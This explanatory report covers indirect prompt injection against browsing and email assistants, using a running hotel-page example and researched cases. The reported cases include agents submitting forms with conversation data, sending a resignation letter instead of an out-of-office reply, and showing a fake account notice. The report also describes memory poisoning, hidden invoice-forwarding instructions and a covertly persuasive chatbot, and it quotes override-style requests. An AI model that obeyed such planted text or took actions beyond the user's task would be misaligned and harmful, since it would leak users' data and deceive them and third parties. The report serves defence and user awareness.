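# Risks of AI assistants acting on web page content: from summaries to messages, links and actions

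## How a web page can give instructions to an AI assistant

A browsing assistant is an AI model that reads web pages for a user, either to answer questions about them or to carry out tasks on them. Most of the text on those pages comes from people the user has never dealt with, and some of it may be written as instructions. If the assistant follows those instructions, whoever wrote them gains some control over the user's assistant. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions in content that an assistant will later read, so that it follows them as if the user had given them.

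The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work on it assumed that the attacker was a user typing text to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text where the system would pick it up, without ever using the system. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications that could search, fetch web addresses and handle email. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed known rule-breaking prompts, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. In other demonstrations, planted text made assistants give false summaries, coax users into revealing their names, and forward the instructions by email to everyone in an address book. The group showed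 that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded.

A chat product with web search, as Bing Chat was, looks up pages itself and answers from them. A sidebar assistant sits next to the page the user already has open. An agentic browser has a built-in assistant that can click, type, navigate and submit forms for the user. One product can now do all of this. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes a side panel that summarises open tabs and drafts emails from the page in view, and an auto browse feature that clicks buttons and fills in forms. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google had opened auto browse to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India. OpenAI has instead given up its separate browser, Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic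 work* set 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

### From the question to the tool call

When a user asks a question about an open web page, the software around the model, called the harness, first has to convert the page into input the model can process. This input can be text, an image or both.

An assistant usually gets a page's text from one of two structures that the browser already keeps. The document object model, or DOM, is a tree of every element on the page. The accessibility tree is a shorter version for screen readers that keeps the buttons, links, headings and form fields but omits most of the layout code. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field that takes up more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. Many websites label their elements poorly,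 so developers often add a screenshot. Claude in Chrome, for instance, takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its panel, and Anthropic warns users that the model can therefore see whatever is on the screen.

Whether an assistant works from screenshots or text affects what the model receives. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an assistant using screenshots has to scroll down to find a button at the bottom of a page, while one using text may have the button in its input from the start. That text may also include a sentence at the bottom of the page, or one that the page's styling hides.

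The harness then puts the converted page into the model's context window, the single stretch of text that also contains the user's request and the developer's rules. The model responds with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to do something outside the chat, such as fetch a web page or send an email. The model can also click on a page element by giving the number the harness has assigned to it, and the harness then performs the click.

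The result, whether a new page or a list of search results, also goes into the context window, and the model produces its next step from the enlarged text. All but the shortest tasks repeat this loop many times. Text from an early page can influence later steps. In most of the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues, the model kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation.

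### Why the model has no firm boundary

Developers label each part of the context window by source, using role tags to mark the developer's rules, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results of tool calls. A web page arrives as a tool result, and training is supposed to teach the model to use tool results as information and never follow instructions in them. But the tags are part of the input the model processes, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

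Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely models follow role tags. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening in which they had tagged every line as the user's. The classifiers still classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85 percent, just as they had under the correct tags.

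They found the same pattern when they tagged text that sounds like a user as a tool result, as happens when someone plants an instruction on a web page. The classifiers classified the text mainly as the user's. This result does not prove that the model will obey the text, but in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded more often when the classifiers had measured more confusion.

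A model may ignore a planted command because it has identified the text as coming from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Identifying the source would protect the model however the command was worded, but detecting familiar attacks works only until someone words an attack differently. Ye and colleagues think that current defences work mostly by detecting familiar attacks.

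Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. A visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form on a website, and a carelessly written site pastes it into a command of its own, which the database runs. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against the comparison. It argues that a language model offers no place to put such a separation, because it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

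David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but if a language model stays confusable, they can only make the trick harder to perform and limit what it achieves.

Other papers leave slightly more room for the possibility of separating instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as a research problem, with the proviso "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses designs that might do better, including blocks of text that the model cannot treat as instructions and external software that decides which content may authorise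 an action. According to the survey, today's labels and written warnings help but are not a hard security boundary.

Even an assistant that could reliably tell its user's instructions apart from the text of a web page would need a policy for instructions on the page, because users want some of them followed. A user who asks an assistant to apply for a parking permit expects it to read the council's directions and act on them. An assistant that never let page text influence its actions would be useless for such tasks. Some publishers already write instructions for AI readers with no evident ill intent. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) reports finding a software vendor's documentation that contained an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. The assistant would therefore have to identify each instruction on a page and decide whether to follow it.

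### Who can put text on a page

People other than a site's owner also write its content. Customers leave reviews, readers leave comments, sellers write their own listings, and advertising networks fill slots with content the owner may never see. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements showing third parties on 92 percent of web pages and a median of 66 per site among the thousand most popular sites. These third parties bring in others, and about half of all websites display content that they did not load themselves.

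Browsers have long restricted what each party's code on a page can do to the others. Much of that separation is lost when the harness converts the page to plain text. In Iqbal's example, an advertisement and the site's own checkout button end up side by side in that text.

All of this is untrusted content, meaning text or images from a page, email or file whose author has no authority to direct the assistant. Content from an honest author is untrusted too. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a seller who is allowed to write a product listing on a shopping site but has no access to the buyer's data, no special permissions and no way to change the assistant. The seller can still word the listing to steer the buyer's assistant. They argue that permission to publish on a page gives no authority over the agents that read it.

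Instructions on a web page can reach an AI assistant even when people cannot see them. In September 2026, Saxton put up a mock council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, one visible and five hidden in different ways. The software that extracted the page's text ignored its styling, so it included white text on a white background, a block that browsers do not display, and an element one pixel in size. It left out a comment in the page's code and the written description attached to an image. Four of the six instructions, including the visible one, reached the model, and they looked no different from the text about collection days.

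The model answered the question about the bins correctly on all three routes that Saxton tried, reported the instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. Saxton tested only one page and one home-built system, and does not rely on the result, calling a refusal that the model chooses "a behaviour, not a control".

Where instructions can be hidden depends on how the page is converted into input for the assistant. Greshake and colleagues put their instructions in code comments, which the Bing Chat sidebar of 2023 received but Saxton's extractor discarded. An assistant that works only from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, since it receives only what the browser draws, but it could still receive an instruction inside a picture.

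### What the assistant may do next

When a model follows an instruction planted in a web page, the damage depends on what the assistant can send out. The assistant may summarise pages, draft messages, retrieve links, or act in accounts where the user is logged in.

| Use | What leaves the assistant | Who sees it first | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | An answer on the screen | The user | Yes, until the user acts on it |
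| Drafting messages | A draft, or a finished message if the assistant may send | The user sees a draft; the recipient sees a sent message | A draft, yes; a sent message, rarely |
| Retrieving links | A request to a web server, with everything written in the address | The operator of the server | No |
| Acting in accounts | Clicks, form entries and orders under the user's login | The website, which takes them for the user's own | Sometimes: a booking may allow cancellation, but disclosed data stays disclosed |

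Opening a link is the easiest of these actions to underrate, because to the user it looks like reading. But according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), it also sends the site the full address requested, and websites commonly log those addresses. Any private information in the address is therefore sent to the site too.

Acting in a user's accounts covers the widest range of actions, and vendors require the most review and confirmation for it. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before the task starts and confirms sensitive steps along the way. In the same instructions, Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

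The user's request does not determine which row of the table applies. Brave, a browser maker, tested Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents browse the web, by asking for a summary of a page that contained invisible instructions. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports that instead of producing the summary, the agent went to a form on another site, filled it with the conversation so far and submitted it. The hidden instructions could cause this because the agent was able to submit forms, even though the user had asked only for a summary.

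Brave contrasts this with Cotypist, an autocomplete program for Mac computers. Text planted in a document could change Cotypist's suggestions, but a person still had to press a key to accept them. Mozilla confirmed the Tabstack flaw in May 2026 and had fixed it by 1 June. Such a fix blocks one route of attack in one product but does not change the shared context window.

### The hotel page

Suppose a user planning two nights by the sea has a hotel's page open on a travel site and asks an AI assistant whether the rooms are quiet and whether the price includes breakfast. Breakfast costs extra, according to the page, and several guests complain in their reviews about traffic at night. The hotel's description was supplied by a booking agent who earns a commission on every reservation. At the end of it, the agent has added white text on a white background telling AI assistants to recommend the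 hotel, pass the traveller's dates and contact details to the agent, and complete the booking if possible.

Any assistant might ignore this, as the model did with the bin collections, but if it doesn't, the harm depends on what the assistant can do. One that can only summarise can give a slanted answer. It may call the rooms quiet and leave out the traffic, though the user can still scroll down to the reviews. If the assistant can also write email, it can write to the agent with the dates and a telephone number, and the user can check the message first only if the assistant stops at a draft. An assistant that retrieves links can deliver the same details by requesting a web address on the agent's server, while the user sees only a reply about breakfast. An assistant working in the user's travel account can reserve the room and charge the saved card.

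## Summaries and answers altered by the page

When a page misleads an assistant that can only produce text, the attack has no effect until someone reads the answer and believes it. If the booking agent's hidden text gets the assistant to call the hotel's rooms quiet, a user who believes it pays for two nights above a busy road. This kind of attack is called outcome manipulation. It changes the content of an answer, or a choice within the task the user set, without adding steps to the task.

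### Slanted facts and forced praise

The simplest form of the attack changes what a summary emphasises or leaves out. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma (2025) built 282 web pages, half of them clean and half containing instructions in parts of the code that browsers do not display, such as image descriptions and page metadata. Two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, summarised every page. Using similarity scores and manual reading, Verma found that a significant proportion of the planted instructions had changed the meaning or style of the summary. Similarity scores can show that a summary changed, but not whether it would give a reader a false belief.

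Hidden instructions may change an assistant's verdict more easily than its description. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hid instructions in scientific papers and had language models review them. Most of the models recommended accepting every paper when the instruction was favourable and none when it was unfavourable. But the summaries in the reviews hardly changed, and stayed almost as close to human reviewers' summaries as those were to one another. A reader who checked a summary against the paper would have found little wrong with it, and might have trusted the verdict more as a result. An answer about the hotel could likewise give the right price and distance to the beach, then end with a recommendation that the booking agent wrote.

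Businesses already try to influence AI answers through text on their pages. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from live websites. The page of a spa in Costa Rica contained instructions for AI systems to write only praise and to claim advantages over competitors, hidden in text that was shrunk to nothing and coloured to match the background. A site impersonating a well-known betting platform used a visible line in its footer, where few people look, to present itself as the only trustworthy source for Indian users.

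Some site owners address AI summarisers for honest reasons. In a scan of the public web published in April 2026, Google found pages with requests for AI systems to add context that would help readers. Google counts these as benign but notes that the same method would work for adding misinformation or sending readers to another site. Unit 42 opens its own article by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

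### A false warning in the assistant's own window

Chat products convert formatting codes in the model's output into headings, clickable links and pictures. *ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published on 29 May 2026, describes how an attacker could use this, through text on a web page, to place a phishing message inside ChatGPT (a fraudulent notice that lures people to the attacker's site).

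Researchers added a block of text to a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The text prescribed a format for any summary of the page, an ordinary summary followed by an account notice. The researchers then opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project, then reported that someone had added a new device to the user's account and gave a link to click. The link led to a site the researchers had chosen, and nothing in the window showed that the notice came from the page.

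In a second version, the researchers replaced the link with a QR code. A user who scans the code opens the site on a phone, where the computer's protections, such as the link preview and the password manager's address check, don't apply. In a third version, which needed no click or scan, ChatGPT's interface automatically loaded a picture from an address the researchers had chosen, and the server there recorded the user's IP address, the browser type and the time of the answer.

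The attack also worked on an ordinary page that the researchers hosted themselves, so it did not depend on GitHub. The flaw is not in Firefox, which only passes the page along. Permiso demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it succeeds. When the company reported it to OpenAI on 29 April, OpenAI replied that the report lacked enough detail to reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI's disclosure programme classed first as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso's timeline, which ends on the day of publication, lists no fix.

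Many people have learned to distrust an email about a new device on their account, but they have had less reason to distrust the same notice in ChatGPT's window, where they might expect OpenAI to put a real one.

### Recommendations saved to memory

Many assistants keep notes on their users between conversations, including preferences, current projects and standing instructions. If someone plants a claim in those notes, it can bias answers given weeks later about other pages. Microsoft (2026) calls the commercial version of this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one attempt involved a security vendor. Much of the practice stems from free tools that generate the links, which their makers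 advertise as a way to get a website into AI memory.

Companies that try to influence visitors' AI assistants usually do so with a button on their website labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes the request for a summary that the visitor expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

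The instruction reaches the model as the user's own message, so this is not strictly indirect prompt injection. A model that never obeyed text from a web page could still obey it. Protection would have to come from something else, such as a rule that the assistant must ask the user before it saves a memory from a pre-filled request. Microsoft notes that hidden text in pages, emails and documents can also reach an assistant's memory, but the attempts it counted used links.

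The count covers only attempts. According to Microsoft, success varied between assistants and over time, and several reported behaviours no longer occurred when tested. The company's main example is an invented case in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation. Users can usually inspect and delete what an assistant has saved about them, but they have little reason to check unless they suspect a problem.

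Memory would also let the booking agent influence the user's later searches. Suppose the hidden text on the hotel page causes the assistant to save the agency as the user's preferred source for hotels. The user could read the reviews, reject this hotel, and still see the agency's choices first when planning a trip to another town in spring.

### How many pages contain planted instructions

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The addresses were on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases known from earlier attacks and their variants, and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.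 They rejected about half of the 31,206 matches, such as tutorials and news articles that only quote an attack, which left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages.

Only the Common Crawl part can show how common such pages are, because the other two searches looked specifically for suspicious text. It contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. These pages belonged to just 285 hosts. Much of the text was copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the injections across all three sources.

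The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total number of injections.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not copy this text or train on it |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain phrase in a form or job application |
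| Override without a clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Praise, recommend or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the developer's rules or secret keys |

Most of this text is aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk. A large part is defensive, such as an author's notice forbidding AI companies to train on a poem, even if it begins with the same words as an attack. The 1,521 injections meant to manipulate reputation, about a tenth of the total, are the most directly relevant to summaries. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or a product, 542 included a demand for citation and 502 included a demand for a positive review. These categories again overlap. All the demands for citation came from two hosts.

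In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6 percent of injections to site operators, 17.6 percent to people who supply content such as job advertisements or marketplace listings, and 1.8 percent to users who post comments or other contributions. The booking agent belongs to the second group. The instructions also tend to stay up. About two thirds of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

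#### How much of it people can see

About 87 percent of the injections were hidden from people. Just over half of all the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not show. A program that takes in the server's whole response would receive these headers, but an assistant that reads an open page through the document object model or the accessibility tree would not, because neither includes them.

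Other injections were in ordinary page elements, where text is normally visible. When the researchers returned to these in January 2026, they could still check 2,939. Styling hid 2,703 of them, most often by making the text nearly the same colour as its background or by placing other elements on top of it.

By contrast, Unit 42 found that 37.8 percent of the injections in its data were in plain visible text. Part of the gap is because Unit 42's list of delivery methods has no category for HTTP headers, but even among the ordinary page elements that Khodayari and colleagues could check, only 8 percent of injections were visible. The rest of the gap probably reflects where each group looked. Unit 42 used its company's security monitoring, and it gives percentages without the number of pages behind them. Software that looks only for hidden text could therefore miss many injections, including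 lines like the one in the betting site's footer.

#### Crude so far, and increasing

Google's scan also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model sort the results by intent, and had people check what remained. Besides the helpful notes, Google found pranks that change an assistant's tone, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these came from individuals experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

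Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32 percent. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise may be from a small base. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, partly because assistants can now do more, which makes them better targets. Some of the promotional text already looked like the output of automated marketing software.

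An injection has no effect until an assistant opens the page, so some attackers now also try to draw assistants to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler: a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that an AI agent looking for information would be more likely to find them.

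These counts can miss injections that the searches were not designed to find. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases of the kind that tell a model to ignore its instructions, so they largely found injections that try to replace the model's task outright. This weakens their finding that 99 percent of injections were of this type, and their conclusion that attackers rarely bother with subtle persuasion. A product listing worded persuasively to win an AI's recommendation contains no such phrase. Their search also missed instructions inside images, many instructions in languages other than English, and pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound, and how much it misses is unknown.

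### How often models follow them when summarising

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different ones at random from their collection, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in each of four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read all the results. In 81 trials, the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page, an attack success rate of 1.6 percent.

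| Page format | What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words alone, with all page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as the browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

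Plain text was the riskiest format. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a model can use signs in the page code that a sentence is hidden, such as a comment marker or a style rule. Once the harness strips the code away, the hidden sentence looks like any other.

The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because these formats are long, and some trials failed when the page did not fit into the model's context window. The researchers warn against mistaking such failures for resistance. Excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4 percent, so most of the difference from plain text remains.

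Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 4.2 percent of trials, and in 8 percent when they received plain text. The rate was 0.6 percent for medium-sized models, 1.2 percent for large ones and 0.6 percent for the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. The closed models pointed out the planted instruction most often, in a quarter of trials, compared with about one in twenty for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

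The figures are reassuring about crude commands but less informative about the hotel page. Most of the sampled instructions ask for something unrelated to a summary, such as random numbers, so a model can easily distinguish them from what the user wanted. An instruction to leave out the traffic noise, however, is compatible with writing a summary. The hidden instructions in scientific papers were also compatible with the task, since a reviewer has to reach some verdict, and most of the models tested on them gave the attacker's answer every time. The two experiments used different models and documents, so the contrast is only suggestive.

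The researchers also tested only one task, in a single step, and no assistant that could act. They do not claim that an altered summary would carry over into later actions. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, though Anthropic and Google build browser assistants on them. Even a page that rarely alters answers can alter many of them if enough people ask about it.

### What readers do with a slanted answer

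Whether an altered summary does harm depends on the reader. There appears to be no published experiment in which people read summaries altered by hidden text on a web page. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which the researchers or a chatbot's operator introduced the slant.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rewrote the summaries by hand so that each judgement had a positive and a negative version, such as the camera being easy or difficult to use. They then asked 278 people in the United States how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Participants answered after reading the seller's description, and again after reading the AI summary and after reading a set of real reviews, which came in either order.

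The summaries moved opinion toward their slant by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. By the study's regression estimates, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews and by about 0.6 when they read it afterwards. A positive summary read first raised them by only about 0.3, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already made a good impression, which left less room for improvement. If the pattern carries over to the hotel, the booking agent would gain less from false praise than from a false complaint about a rival.

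When the summary and the real reviews disagreed, participants gave more weight to the reviews, which could overturn opinions they had formed from the summary. Participants also said they found the reviews more useful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews. Outside it, people ask for a summary largely to avoid reading the reviews, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it.

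A conversation can steer people further than a short summary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. The share was similar, at 26.8 percent, when the chatbot only showed sponsored books first, but it rose to 61.2 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people.

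Only 22.3 percent of participants who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 percent), but only 14.6 percent reported bias. Labelling the books as sponsored, with a warning beforehand, made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the experiment's purpose and offered a dollar in place of the book, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

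In this experiment the operator controlled the chatbot's instructions for the whole conversation. Someone who plants text on a page has less control, since the model may ignore the text and the user may ask about something else. The 61 percent figure therefore indicates how far a fully compromised assistant could steer its user, and does not predict the effect of a single hotel page. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), an analysis of browsing records from a consumer panel, offers some evidence of steering outside the laboratory. It concludes that assistants can move people toward brands they had shown no previous interest in, though it concerns ordinary recommendations with no attacker involved.

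### Whether an assistant that only reads is safe

The evidence only partly supports treating a read-only assistant as harmless. Such an assistant cannot send messages or spend money, and users can still check its summary against the page. Most planted instructions found on the web are crude, the better models rarely follow them when summarising, and people who read the real reviews can recover from a bad summary.

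Products described as read-only often do more than read. When ChatGPT's interface loaded Permiso's picture, it sent information to a stranger's server without the user clicking anything. An assistant that saves a memory makes a change that outlasts the conversation. Developers can prevent both problems by not loading pictures from addresses that came from a page and by asking the user before saving anything to memory. They can also mark which links in an answer came from the page, so that a false account notice no longer looks like the assistant's own.

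Such measures don't protect a user who believes a wrong answer. Safety then depends on the user checking the answer, and the experiments give little reason to expect that people will notice when they need to. Showing readers the source first would probably help, given how much order affected Wang and colleagues' participants, but it would also remove some of the convenience that makes people ask for a summary.

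How much this matters depends on the question. A wrong answer about traffic noise gives the user two bad nights, while a wrong answer about a medicine or an investment can do far more harm. Even when the assistant can only write text, a user who trusts its answer may take the step that it could not. If the summary of the hotel page ends with a link to secure the rate before midnight, the user may follow it and type a card number into the booking agent's form.

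## Messages drafted or sent on the user's behalf

Once an assistant can write messages, text planted on a web page can mislead people who have never seen the page. Unlike a user who doubts a summary, someone who receives an email can't check the page it was based on, and usually judges the email by the sender's name.

Microsoft (2026) describes an invoice fraud, with no AI assistant involved, in which someone posed as senior executives of several companies and asked each company's accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. The attacker put the chief executive's name in the sender field, the reply-to field and the signature, and added a fabricated invoice and email conversation. Messages sent by an assistant with access to an executive's mailbox need no such forgery, because they come from the real account and can continue a real conversation.

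To write a useful reply, the assistant often has to read earlier private messages, which go into the same context window as any text an attacker has planted. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks for a summary of unread email, and one of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The sender has no access to the mailbox and relies on the agent's access.

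Suppose the user who asked about the hotel now tells the assistant to write to a friend who is joining the trip, describe the hotel and ask whether it suits them. The hidden text from the hotel page is still in the context window. The assistant writes a friendly draft that calls the rooms quiet and includes a link to secure the rate before midnight. It also copies in the booking agent and gives the dates and both travellers' phone numbers, including the friend's, which it found in an old email.

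### What a user can notice in a draft

No published study appears to have measured which problems people notice when they check an assistant's drafts, so the best guide to what they are likely to notice is what a mail program shows them.

If the booking agent's address is added to a message to one friend, the user will probably see it and delete it, but they could easily miss it in a reply to fifteen people. Many mail programs also show a contact's name in place of the full address, which helps an attacker who picks a familiar name.

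Users will usually notice content that is out of character or that they know is false. They are less likely to notice a false claim about something they asked the assistant to find out. The assistant has already told the hotel user that the rooms are quiet, so the sentence in the draft looks right. Neither the earlier answer nor the draft mentions the traffic noise, so the user sees nothing to question.

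Links and attachments take more work to check. The visible words of a link can differ from its destination, and a user who looks up the destination still has to know the hotel's real web address. An attachment appears as a file name, so the user has to open it to find out whether the assistant attached the right file or an altered one.

A draft may not show when the message will be sent. If the assistant can schedule messages, it could accept an offer before the friend has replied, or send a payment request when nobody is at work to question it. An out-of-office reply is an extreme case, since the user approves the text once and the mail service then sends it to everyone who writes while the user is away.

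A draft can also contain invisible text, because the styling that hides words on a web page also works in email. A careful user who keeps the telephone numbers from the booking agent can still send the friend a false claim about quiet rooms, along with any hidden text.

### What changes when the assistant sends

Nylas, a company that makes email tools for developers, points out in a guide to preventing prompt injection that a user can delete a bad draft with one click, but nobody can recall a sent message once it reaches someone's inbox. Some mail services hold outgoing messages for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel, but this helps only if the sender is watching.

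Suppose the hotel user has allowed the assistant to send routine messages without review. The same email goes to the friend, with the booking agent copied in. The friend hasn't seen the hotel's page or its reviews, but pays a deposit through the link because someone they trust recommended the place and there is a deadline. When the user finds the email in the sent folder that evening, they can send a correction about the rooms, but the telephone numbers have already been shared.

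The user may have asked only for a draft. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a case in Atlas, a browser the company has since withdrawn. OpenAI had trained a language model to look for attacks on the browser's agent. This model could test an instruction on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the instruction before finalizing it.

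One attack it found used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across this email, followed its instruction and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. This is control-flow hijacking, which makes the assistant take steps that were not part of the user's task. The false claim about quiet rooms, by contrast, is outcome manipulation.

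OpenAI says in the same post that it designs agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but its description of the attack doesn't mention such a request. The attacking model could also read the agent's full reasoning, an advantage outsiders don't have. Dataconomy (2025) reports that after a security update, the agent identified the planted instruction while scanning the inbox and alerted the user.

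OpenAI advises users to give agents specific tasks and avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." That probably helps, but the attack worked even though the user had made a specific request, for an out-of-office reply.

Removing the ability to send protects the user even when the model follows a planted instruction. Nylas estimates that 80 percent of the useful work of email agents is sorting, summarising and drafting, which needs no permission to send, though this figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. For tasks that do require sending, Nylas recommends keeping the sending tool away from the part of the system that reads untrusted mail.

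### An invoice fraud with instructions for assistants

Criminals have begun to write emails aimed at both people and AI assistants. Mascellino (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails of this kind. On 22 October, the email security vendor Sublime Security saw an invoice fraud that used the same approach. Trent (2026) describes it in detail in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

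The emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader. They went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. Each asked the recipient to pay an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, with a 10 percent discount that would soon expire. A fabricated chain of earlier replies appeared below the request.

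Each email also contained an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the message, with the attached PDF unchanged, to an address in the target company's own domain that looked like part of its accounts payable department. The instruction was written in characters that mail programs do not display, inside a block of invisible text. Trent thinks the attacker had researched each company, because the forwarding address included a variation of the controller's username.

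An assistant that followed the instruction would have sent the invoice to the accounts department from the controller's real mailbox, which staff could easily take as approval. It would not have had to make a payment or send confidential data outside the company. The attackers in Microsoft's case had to forge an executive's name in several places to get a similar effect. A user who checked the forward before it was sent would have seen an internal address and an invoice, neither unusual in a controller's mail. But the email would probably have arrived only if the attacker had correctly guessed the name of a mailbox at the company.

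Nobody has reported an assistant that followed the hidden instructions. When Sublime tested the hidden text on several models, some never mentioned it, some included it in their summary of the email, and others recognised the attack and recommended reporting the message. Trent's account lists no model that forwarded the email and no company that paid. The models that repeated the text had clearly received it, but this does not show what they would do if they could forward mail.

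In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had been seeing in real email were attempts to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. These attempts appeared in less than 1 percent of the traffic the company saw, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*. Trent describes attacks on inbox agents as experimental and expects more of them as companies let agents act on mail. That seems likely, because hidden text takes almost no effort to add to a fraud that can still succeed by deceiving the recipient. But there is no evidence yet that the hidden text has earned anyone money.

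### The email that led Claude to delete an inbox

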